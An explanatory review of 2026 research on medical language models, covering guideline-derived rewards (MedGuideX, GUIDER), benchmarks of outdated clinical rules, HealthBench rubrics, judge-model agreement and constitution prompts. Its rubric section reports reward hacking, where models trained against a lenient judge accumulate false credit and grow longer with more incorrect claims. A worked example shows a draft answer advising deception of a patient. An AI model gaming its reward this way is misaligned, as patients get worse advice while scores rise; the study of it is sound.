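Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, started from an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, all from American sources because recommendations differ between countries. A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from them. The team dropped 827 that did not pair a condition with a concrete action, along with 127 near-duplicates. It converted the remaining 3,796 into decision trees, of which 2,800 passed a language model's check for clear conditions, complete branches and support in the source. Of these, 2,793 became working Python functions. Shen and colleagues describe only automated checks at these stages, so no named doctor vouches for any of the functions, whereas MYCIN's builders recorded the author of every rule.

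An Australian rule, which is not in that American collection, is small enough to follow through the whole process. Acute rheumatic fever is an inflammatory illness that can follow a streptococcal infection and damage the heart valves. To prevent another attack, patients take regular antibiotics for years. After one episode without heart disease, the current Australian guideline sets the minimum at five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. As a function, the rule could look like this:

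```python
def stop_age(age_at_last_episode, heart_disease):
    if heart_disease:
        return "use the heart-disease schedule"
    if age_at_last_episode < 16:
        return 21
    return age_at_last_episode + 5
```

Each of the function's three branches is a path through the decision tree. The computer then generates fictional patients who together cover every condition in the tree, without letting "no action" answers dominate. For a girl with no heart disease whose only episode was at 14, the function returns 21. This gives a factual question (when may she stop?), a correct answer, and a path through the tree. A language model writes out the path as an explanation: she has no heart disease and was under 16, so she continues until 21.

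The program also generates counterfactual questions, which hide one fact about the patient and change another. For example, the model might be told that a girl had her episode at 14 and that the function returned 21, but not whether she has heart disease. It must give the result if the episode had come at 18. To do this, it infers that she has no heart disease, since only patients without it get 21, then changes the age to 18 and keeps everything else fixed, which gives 23. The team discarded changes that don't affect the answer, such as moving the episode from 14 to 15. The pipeline produced 4,963 factual and 5,028 counterfactual questions.

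The team first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, to imitate the written explanations and answers for both kinds of question. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made 24 attempts at each factual question. An attempt in the wrong format scored −1. Otherwise, the program compared the final answer with the function's output and gave 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

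The training method, GRPO, scores each attempt by subtracting its group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 18 of the 24 attempts give the correct answer, 21, and the other six give 19, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 24 are correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

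This reward needs no judge model to decide whether an answer is medically right, which removes one source of error. But it checks only the last line, so an attempt that reaches 21 because "antibiotics stop at adulthood everywhere" receives the same reward of 1 as an attempt that follows the rule. Shen and colleagues also wrote a stricter reward for counterfactual questions, which requires both the correct hidden fact and the correct final answer. In their comparisons, the model did better when they used counterfactual questions only for fine-tuning, so they did not train the final version on the stricter reward.

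### How well MedGuideX did

Shen and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). MedQA contains questions from American medical licensing exams. In the other three, the model has to give a diagnosis based on published case reports or hospital records.

| Version | Average accuracy over four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.29 |
| Fine-tuned on plain guideline text | 48.45 |
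| Three worked guideline examples in the prompt | 54.08 |
| Guideline passages retrieved for each question | 54.12 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge model scoring guideline consistency | 56.15 |
| MedGuideX-9B | 58.77 |
| GPT-5.0, a much larger commercial model | 65.30 |

(The four scores printed for MedGuideX-9B actually average 58.85, a difference too small to matter.)

Training on plain guideline text made the model worse. It learned to continue or reproduce guideline documents, which is poor practice for answering questions about patients. More surprisingly, adding a judge model seems to have lowered the score by about two and a half points. That version started from the same fine-tuned model as MedGuideX and kept the reward for a correct answer, but added a judge's score for whether the reasoning fitted a retrieved recommendation. A noisy judge, or a recommendation that did not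 fit the case, would explain the drop.

The low score for retrieval is weak evidence about retrieval in general. The search program matched words, took the top three passages and cut each to 700 characters, though the original sections could run to about 4,500 words. The relevant criterion would often have been in the text it removed.

The model improves on the base model, but probably by less than the average gain. The team used MedCaseReasoning and MedQA to choose the training recipe and the final saved version of the model, and the gains on those two benchmarks were 8.7 and 6.9 percentage points. On the two benchmarks not used for those choices, the gains were 3.6 and 3.0 points. None of the four measures guideline adherence, the degree to which a model's decisions or reasoning steps match a guideline. A model can diagnose appendicitis correctly without following any recommendation about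 it, so the scores show better diagnosis but not how often the model would comply with the 2,793 functions on a new patient.

Two practising physicians compared the explanations that MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5.0 gave for 30 cases both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians did not know which model had written which explanation. Each judged 20 cases, ten of them shared, for a total of 40 comparisons.

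| Quality | MedGuideX preferred | GPT-5.0 preferred | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear and concise | 17 | 16 | 7 |

Shen and colleagues exclude ties from their win rates, so the 85 per cent for faithfulness comes from 20 comparisons. In the other 20, the physicians saw no difference. The clearest win is for completeness, which favours explanations that mention more findings. The cases also exclude every wrong diagnosis, so the physicians never compared explanations in the situation where doctors most need to recognise a bad one.

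### Rewarding the route as well as the answer

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, tried to reward the steps a model takes to reach its answer. Their method, GUIDER, trains a model to write out a short sequence of clinical criteria and actions before answering. A process reward scores such steps rather than the final answer. They identify two reasons why it is hard to derive a process reward from a guideline.

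More than one valid line of reasoning can lead to the same answer. For the 14-year-old, one doctor may check that she was under 16 and go straight to 21. Another may add five to 14, get 19, and choose 21 because it is later. A reward based on similarity to a single reference line of reasoning would give one of these doctors a lower score. Bhatt and Zitnik cite a blood test for suspected heart attack, which the British and Brazilian guidelines both recommend, but after different sequences of checks.

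A model can also follow a valid guideline path perfectly and still answer wrongly, because the path may stop before it reaches the answer. For example, the path may end at "this patient needs long-term antibiotics" when the question was how long to continue them.

GUIDER handles the first problem by generating several routes. The same model plays two parts, with different prompts. As a controller, it learns from reference routes that annotators derived from the guidelines, and for each case it proposes four routes of its own. As the policy, the part that will eventually answer questions, it makes four attempts, each with a route and an answer. The training program compares each attempt's route with all four proposals:

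$$R_{\text{proc}}(\hat z)=\sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m\,s_m\,J(\hat z,z^{(m)})$$

Here $\hat z$ is the attempt's route and $z^{(m)}$ a proposal. The score $s_m$ measures how much of the reference route that proposal covers, the weight $w_m$ favours proposals with better coverage, and $J$ measures how similar the two routes are. The full reward deals with the second problem:

$$R=R_{\text{ans}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{ans}}\,R_{\text{proc}}$$

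$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Bhatt and Zitnik set $\lambda$ to 0.2. If $R_{\text{proc}}$ runs from 0 to 1, the possible results are:

| Attempt | $R_{\text{ans}}$ | $R_{\text{proc}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, perfect route | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Right answer, partly matching route | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Right answer, route off the guideline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
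| Wrong answer, perfect route | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The guideline therefore adds at most 20 per cent to the reward for a correct answer. Like the penalty in the sepsis model, it makes some choices more likely than others but rules none out.

The bonus can matter more than its size suggests, because GUIDER also uses GRPO. Suppose four attempts earn 1.2, 1, 0 and 0. After GRPO adjusts for their average and spread, they count for +1.17, +0.81, −0.99 and −0.99, so training encourages the right answer that departs from the guideline almost as strongly as the one that follows it. If all four answers are right but only one follows the guideline, the rewards are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, and the adjusted values are +1.73 for that answer and −0.58 for the others. Once the model usually gets a question right, the bonus is often the only difference between attempts, and training then discourages correct answers reached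 by a path the guideline doesn't list.

Bhatt and Zitnik trained the method mainly on MedGUIDE, a benchmark built from cancer guidelines (and unrelated to MedGuideX). On held-out MedGUIDE questions, the same 14-billion-weight model did as follows under different training:

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
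| The same, then reinforcement learning on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and reference routes | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

In the middle rows, training on answers raised accuracy by more than 25 points but adherence by only about six. A developer who reports only accuracy could therefore have a model that usually gets the answer right without following the guideline. Training on reference routes raised adherence to 71.3, but accuracy was 14 points lower than with training on answers alone. GUIDER achieved both high accuracy and high adherence on this test.

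The method taught the model a particular set of guidelines well, but only part of that carried over to material outside its training, where its results are weaker. On RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions, a judge model scores answers from 0 to 5. GUIDER scored 1.9, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 2.8. On CancerGUIDE, another cancer benchmark with the same scale, GUIDER scored 2.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.6.

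The measure of similarity is also crude. The program lowercases the words in each route, removes common words and anything of one or two characters, then divides the number of words the routes share by the number of different words across both. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that this can miss equivalent steps expressed in different words. It can also treat different steps as identical. "No heart disease: continue penicillin to age 21" and "Heart disease: continue penicillin to age 40" give different instructions for different patients, but the program removes "no", "to", "21" and "40" and gives the pair the maximum similarity of 1. It also removes the codes that cancer guidelines use for a tumour's size and spread, such as T1, T3, N0 and M1, when they are written separately. The requirement for a correct answer limits the harm, but a model can still earn the full bonus for a route that contains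 the wrong stage.

Bhatt and Zitnik argue that if a model writes out the steps to its answer in the guideline's terms, a clinician can check each one against the guideline. This would give a doctor or review board the kind of reasons accountability requires, if the written steps actually produced the answer, which neither paper tests.

### When the rule changes or the country does

Both finished models answer from their weights, with no guideline in front of them. Whatever rules they hold date from training.

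*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested how well 28 commercial and open models knew current Australian rules. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions on subsidised medicines, billing, professional obligations, urgent referral, and immunisation and screening. Each question has one checkable answer, and a program marks responses by exact match. Each model received every question twice, once alone and once with the text of the governing rule.

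Without the rule, accuracy ranged from 51.5 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Across all the models, Epstein counted 791 cases in which a model got a question wrong with the rule, without it, or both. In 684 of them (86 per cent), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right without the rule but wrong with it. Most of the errors therefore came from not having the rule rather than from being unable to apply it. With the rule supplied, every model answered at least 90 per cent of the paired questions correctly.

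That result reflects retrieval under ideal conditions, because the models received the exact clause from which Epstein had written the answer. In 37 of the questions, the clause contained part of the answer word for word. In the others, supplying it still fixed 81 per cent of the failures. The questions also skew towards precise administrative rules (more than a third concern billing), and no second clinician has yet reviewed the answers. But in a separate test of ten models in July, live web search raised every model's score to between 84 and 95 per cent, including on questions where the easiest answer to find online is outdated or foreign.

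Without the current rule, models sometimes gave an outdated or foreign one. Epstein could classify 153 of the wrong answers from July, but not another 418. Of the 153, 66 per cent were old Australian rules, 22 per cent were from another country, and 12 per cent matched no rule anywhere. On one question about a vaccine for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 of them gave the previous Australian recommendation. On another, about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave an antibiotic dose from foreign guidance. When the models were given the current rule, all 28 answered the first question correctly and 27 answered the second correctly.

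The rheumatic fever rule caused a different kind of error. Epstein had taken his answer from a 2017 review, which gave ten years or until age 21, but the Australian guideline had reduced the ten years to five in 2020. He therefore marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current figure and eight right for giving the old one. His automated check for outdated sources missed the mistake, and he found it only while analysing the results.

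Such a mistake moves each benchmark score by less than a percentage point, but in a training pipeline the program that marks the answers also shapes the model. If the function above had contained the 2017 rule, the correct answer for the 14-year-old would have scored 0 and an answer of 24 would have scored 1. Reinforcement learning would then have trained a model that applied the current rule to prescribe three unnecessary years of antibiotics instead. Shen and colleagues kept the newest of any duplicate guidelines, but this doesn't catch newer editions missing from their collection, which builds on one that other researchers used for a model in 2023.

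A developer who learns of a guideline change can find the affected function, alter two numbers, regenerate the questions and train again. Training MedGuideX-9B took little compute, about 49 hours on eight graphics cards. Checking whether the old rule has gone is harder, because the pre-training text still supports it. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, each with a current and an outdated guideline answer among the options. GPT-5 chose the current answer 71 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15 per cent. Accuracy fell steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because more authors have cited them. If so, a model can still choose the old rule even when its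 training data includes the new one.

Accuracy on questions about the rule as it stood in an earlier year was only about a quarter to a half of accuracy on current rules. This matters to anyone reviewing a past decision, because a doctor who treated a patient in 2018 should be judged by the 2018 guideline, and a model is an unreliable source for what that guideline required.

Removing a recommendation altogether may be the hardest update to make in a model's weights. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan and a patient whose bladder-type cancer has progressed after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The European urology guideline dropped its recommendations for the drug in 2025, after its American approval for this cancer was withdrawn. A model can still recommend the drug and cite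 evidence that was valid at the time, which makes the mistake more convincing.

Supplying the new text with the question avoids much of this, but less reliably than Epstein's figures suggest. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from its replacement and had them write the updated advice, which is harder than picking one number out of a clause. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0 per cent of 1,709 revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9 per cent. In the rest it omitted something, such as a restriction on who qualifies for the treatment.

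Incomplete updates are not always dangerous, and a judge model rated 91.6 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations clinically correct. But two clinicians who reviewed 300 responses from the study found 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. When Zeng and colleagues told a smaller model to give the new evidence priority, the share of responses that kept outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent, but the share that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent.

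For a rule as exact as the rheumatic fever one, the simplest solution may be to keep the function and run it on the patient's record when the question comes up. A hospital could update the function quickly and log which version it ran, and different countries could use different versions. But the function needs the age and diagnosis in the right fields, and someone has to decide which of thousands of functions fits the patient. A language model can help with both. Training a model is still useful where the record is messy or no listed rule quite fits, and the function can help test that model. A developer can run both on a thousand invented patients and count how often their answers differ.

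Epstein proposes that regulators treat the model as an ingredient of a medical product and require a minimum score on local rules before any product may contain it. By his account, Australian practices are rarely told which model their software runs on. A doctor who isn't told cannot check whether the model answers correctly about the rules the doctor must follow. Epstein accepts that such a standard could not replace testing the product, because giving a model the rule changed its score by up to 36 points.

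### Whether guidelines are the right target

Some researchers object to using even current guidelines as the training target. Kaul and Khurshid, who want medical AI to learn from treatment outcomes, argue that guidelines set generic professional standards and do not describe the best treatment for a particular person. Guidelines are written for human readers, so their decision trees stay simple and leave out unusual circumstances. Kaul and Khurshid also note that under American law, following a guideline may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not by itself malpractice. A model that grounds every answer in guidelines may therefore learn to give defensible answers instead of correct ones.

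The paper's main example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who often missed her pills. One of her drugs, diltiazem, can cause swelling. She was taking furosemide, which removes fluid, to treat the swelling, and it had worsened her low potassium. Doctors call it a prescribing cascade when one drug is used to treat another's side effect. OpenEvidence, a commercial system that cites guidelines and similar documents, proposed more furosemide and two other drugs. Her physician stopped diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified the schedule, and she improved.

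The example is persuasive about the furosemide, because a decision tree that receives "swollen legs" and "weak heart" can't account for the order in which the drugs were given unless its author included a branch for it. It is a weaker argument against guidelines in general. American heart-failure guidelines advise against diltiazem in patients whose hearts pump as weakly as hers did, so better adherence would have fixed part of the problem. One successful case report also cannot show how often departing from a guideline helps, since doctors seldom publish the departures that went badly.

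The training methods build in the limitation that Kaul and Khurshid describe. GUIDER gives a correct answer 1 of a possible 1.2 points even when the model reaches it by a route outside the guideline, but on MedGUIDE the correct answer comes from the guideline's decision trees. Both GUIDER and MedGuideX give 0 to a treatment that contradicts the guideline, even if it suits the patient better. MedGuideX also discards recommendations that cannot be reduced to a condition and an action, so the model trains only on questions with a definite answer. Epstein included five questions on which the Australian guideline deliberately gives no instruction, and models gave one anyway in 82 per cent of their answers. Training only on definite rules seems likely to strengthen that tendency.

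Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which care matched guidelines only 55 to 60 per cent of the time. Some of these departures are good judgment, and they mention a finding that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which suggests that departing from guidelines can be a form of extra care. But they accept that other departures come from outdated training or lack of knowledge. This supports training models to adhere to guidelines, because a model that reliably proposed the standard treatment would help the patients of those doctors.

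Adherence to guidelines also makes a model's recommendations easier to review. A guideline has a publisher, a date and a text, so a licensing board can compare a recommendation with it and decide whether the model, the guideline or the doctor was at fault. A model trained on outcomes has no such text for comparison, and the sepsis work shows that estimates from old records can be badly misleading. Kaul and Khurshid recognise the practical demand for conformity and hope that AI will improve the guidelines, but that hope doesn't help a clinic decide what to accept from a model today.

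The two sides disagree most about who should make the exceptions. Doctors who depart from a guideline can explain why the patient is different, and they are accountable for the result. A model could propose the standard treatment by default and flag anything in the record that suggests it does not fit, such as swelling that began after a new drug. The doctor would then decide whether to depart from the guideline and record the reason. Neither reward trains a model to do this, because neither gives credit for noticing that a rule does not fit the patient.

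## Doctors' criteria and codes of ethics as standards for a model

A program can check a model's answers against a guideline only if someone has reduced the guideline to conditions and actions. Much of what doctors expect from a good answer doesn't have that form. For example, no short function can check whether a model recognised an emergency from a vague message or respected a patient's refusal of treatment. Developers handle such expectations with rubrics or constitutions. A rubric is a list of written criteria, each worth points, for scoring an answer. A constitution is a written set of principles, such as a medical code of ethics, that developers use to train a model or give to it as instructions. With both, a judge model usually assesses whether an answer complies.

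### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical test scored with rubrics, in 2025. Its 5,000 conversations are with members of the public or clinicians, and each ends with a message for the model to answer. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Another 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many conversations.

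OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how the company now gathers such criteria. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries review example answers, identify what went wrong and describe what an ideal answer would do. Their feedback becomes rubrics. By June 2026 they had reviewed over 700,000 answers.

For each criterion, a judge model decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the most that an answer could earn:

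$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_k p_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0}p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, examine an answer from DR. INFO, their own company's clinical assistant. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia, whose blood clots poorly, had a large bleed into a joint. The team had given clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure was still falling. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor.

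| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. One opening sentence telling the clinician to call the emergency team would have earned 10 points and avoided the penalty, raising the score to 17/25, or 0.68. The points show how much the doctors who wrote the criteria thought that sentence mattered, and any other doctor can read the points and object.

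Ravichandran and colleagues' code then replaces a negative score with zero, so a dangerous answer counts the same as a useless one. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, keeps negative scores for individual cases. Setting each negative score to zero raises the average, which affects comparisons between systems. Ravichandran and colleagues, whose company sells DR. INFO, report an average of 0.68 for the assistant on the 1,000 hardest conversations and 0.46 for GPT-5. The comparison is fair only if both figures treat negative scores the same way.

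The newest results are for HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 63.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, these scores include a deduction of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI created the test, ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the judge, so GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is weak evidence until someone else repeats the comparison.

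Physicians who answered the same questions without AI scored 43.7, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Part of the gap may come from the format, because doctors get no credit for points they leave out as too obvious. But when OpenAI had a separate panel of physicians compare answers to representative health conversations, the panel also rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. Like the benchmark, this study was OpenAI's own, though physicians judged the answers.

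### How far judge models agree with physicians

To check its judge model, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 29,511 answers under the 34 consensus criteria. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a judge marks as met most of the criteria that physicians did and few others. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met", so a judge can't do well by always answering "met". Guessing gives at most about 0.5. GPT-4.1, the original judge, scored 0.709 in OpenAI's report and 0.707 when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 answers.

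On the same measure, physicians agree with each other only slightly more than the judge models agree with them. In *JHealthBench-L*, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 criteria, a score of 0.756. On 52 conversations from the English benchmark, physicians scored 0.728 against one another, and the judge models scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians.

This is a fair argument for using judge models to average over thousands of answers, but not for relying on a single verdict. In about a quarter of cases, two doctors who read the same answer and the same criterion disagree about whether the answer meets it. A licensing board reviewing one piece of advice could not treat a verdict from a judge model or a single physician as settling the matter.

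OpenAI's check also covers only the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and 85 per cent of the 41,180 criteria it applied were each written for a single conversation. OpenAI's check provides no direct evidence about how well a judge model applies criteria of that kind.

A more powerful model may not be a better judge. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared three judge models with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. GPT-5.1, set up as a strict judge, averaged 0.759. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, averaged 0.777, and the project's own judge model averaged 0.826. A hospital or regulator choosing a judge model would therefore need to test it against doctors in its own language.

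### From criteria to rewards

A rubric score needs only a small change to become a reward for reinforcement learning. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this form, in which $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k m_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-m_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

The model now earns points for avoiding a fault, and the reward is always between 0 and 1. The haemophilia answer gets 7/35, or 0.20. If it had included the missing call for help, it would get 27/35, or 0.77.

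Suppose the judge model awards those 8 points even though the answer discussed the dosing of clotting factor without giving a dose. The reward rises to 15/35, or 0.43. Another attempt gives the correct dose but omits the fluids and the call for help, and gets 8/35, or 0.23. Correct marking would have put this second attempt slightly ahead. With the false credit, the first attempt gets nearly twice the reward, so GRPO, the training method from the guideline studies, makes answers that omit the dose more likely.

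*MetaRubric* (2026) calls this mistake "vacuous credit". It removed the required information from answers and found that judges could still award the points. It also found that correcting a false award could reverse which answer training encouraged. Adding explicit checks for the required information or action improved results on medical tasks with text and with images.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues reported higher HealthBench scores from training that rewards separate criteria than from training that rewards a judge's single overall rating. Other teams train on HealthBench itself. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the remaining 1,000 for testing. A high score after such training shows that the model has learned to meet HealthBench's criteria, but it is weaker evidence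 that patients would get better advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the gain is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, twice on 12,519 medical questions, changing only the judge. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9 per cent of criteria, and the other, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1 per cent. After every 25 training steps, they calculated how much of the credit the model received on newly credited criteria was rejected by all three panel models.

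With the cheap judge, the share of new credit that was false rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Before training, the cheap judge had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of all criteria. False credits make up so much of the new credit because they earn the same reward as true ones and are often easier to get. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, the share also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

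Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the cheap one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer satisfied only part of a criterion, treated an implied statement as an explicit one, or accepted a related but different idea. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 false credits across the medical runs and a parallel set of science runs. A criterion such as "recommends clotting factor with a specific dose" is prone to the first kind of mistake, and splitting it into two criteria might help.

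On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the better judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The weaker judge's reward kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes fewer resources to check. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and compare the probabilities the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks while training is working. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

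A better judge did not solve a second problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of the medical questions. The same three panel models, judging overall quality without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after rubric training |
|---|---|
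| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it contains. Such criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that check an answer's truth or forbid something carried 8.6 per cent. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. Although a doctor can list what a good answer about a bleed should mention, nobody can list every false statement an answer might contain. After training, answers were longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

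No doctor compared these answers, the team ran each training setup only once, and an automated program wrote the training criteria. The evidence that rubric training can make advice worse overall therefore rests on judgments from three language models. Still, the fall in factual correctness is serious in medicine, where the harm from one wrong dose can outweigh the benefit of several appropriate warnings.

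### Training on a constitution

Developers need thousands of rubrics because each applies to only one conversation, while a single constitution applies to every conversation. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, the standard way of training a model on a constitution, in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps.

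Suppose one principle requires answers to respect a patient's right to decide about treatment. A woman writes that her father, who is of sound mind, has refused dialysis, and she wants to know how to change his mind. Training would go roughly like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful writes a draft. It advises her to tell him, falsely, that he will die within a week.
2. A copy of the model critiques the draft against a principle picked at random from the constitution. It objects that the advice relies on deceiving a patient who can decide for himself.
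3. The model revises the draft. The new version suggests asking him what he fears about dialysis and arranging for a kidney doctor to explain the alternatives.
4. The process repeats with other principles, and the developer fine-tunes a new model on the revised answers.
5. The new model writes pairs of answers. A judge model chooses the one in each pair that better follows a randomly picked principle, and these choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

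Nobody has to label the answers by hand, and anyone can read the principles if the developer publishes them. But the developer has to retrain the model to change a principle, as with any trained rule. The reward also depends on how the judge model interprets "respect" or "harm", just as it depends on how the judge model interprets a criterion in rubric training.

### Codes of ethics in the system prompt

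A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can rarely afford to retrain it, but it can put the principles in the system prompt. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) test this approach in *MedConstBench* and call these texts constitutions too.

One study gave ten open models four system prompts. One prompt had no ethical content and served as the baseline. The others used the American Medical Association's principles for physicians, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and a simple safety instruction built around "first, do no harm". Each model answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 questions from a public set on medical ethics. Claude wrote the dilemmas, starting from real cases in ethics textbooks, and people then reviewed and filtered them.

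For each answer, the other nine models acted as judges. They scored it from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of the four principles that medical ethics courses usually teach: respecting the patient's choices (autonomy), avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. An answer got 1 for touching on a criterion implicitly and 2 for meeting it explicitly and with good grounds. In total there were over 3.4 million verdicts. The results for the dilemmas were:

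| System prompt | Average of ten models | Lowest-scoring model | Models for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical text | 1.66 | 1.52 | 0 |
| American Medical Association | 1.72 | 1.54 | 2 |
| World Health Organization | 1.73 | 1.25 | 8 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0 |

The WHO text worked best for eight of the ten models on the dilemmas and for seven on the public questions. But it lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the dilemmas from 1.57 to 1.25, a drop that Yang and colleagues do not explain. The model's scores fell on all four principles, yet with the same text its score on the public questions rose slightly, from 1.70 to 1.72. This looks more like a failure to give usable answers to the dilemmas, perhaps because the model refused, than a change in ethical priorities.

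For the other nine models, the WHO text raised the average score by about 0.10, or 5 per cent of the scale. Justice improved most, by about 0.21. Two of the three justice criteria concern the fair distribution of resources and attention to vulnerable groups and accessibility, and the WHO text emphasises equitable access. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models mentioning access because the prompt did. An answer can mention the cost of a treatment without weighing it any better.

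The safety instruction shows that a short text gives little control. Across the ten models, it raised the average score for avoiding harm by 0.02 and lowered the average score for autonomy by 0.06. For half of the models, it made the overall result worse than using no ethical text.

The study used the ten models it was testing as judges, though none judged its own answers. To check the judges, three people scored 100 items. The panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average human score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.59 for a single judge and 0.79 among the people themselves. On a typical item, the panel differed from the human average by 0.26 points, more than twice the usual effect of the WHO text. Averaging over 400 questions cancels random errors, but it would not cancel a shared preference among the judges for answers that sound like a policy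 document.

Most of the models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Yang and colleagues tested three others separately. The largest, gpt-oss-120B, scored 1.82 with no ethical text and 1.84 with the WHO text. The score of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 1.57 to 1.72. Stronger models may have less to gain because they already mention most of what the criteria cover, but three models are too few to be sure.

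Yang and colleagues recommend choosing a text separately for each model. Their procedure rejects any text that lowers the score on any of the four principles by more than 0.1, then picks the remaining text that scores highest on the hospital's top-priority principle. With only 30 test questions, it chose the same text as it did with the full set about 90 per cent of the time. The tolerance is generous, since the typical benefit is also about 0.1. Even so, the procedure would have caught the Llama failure before any patient saw it, and with little testing.

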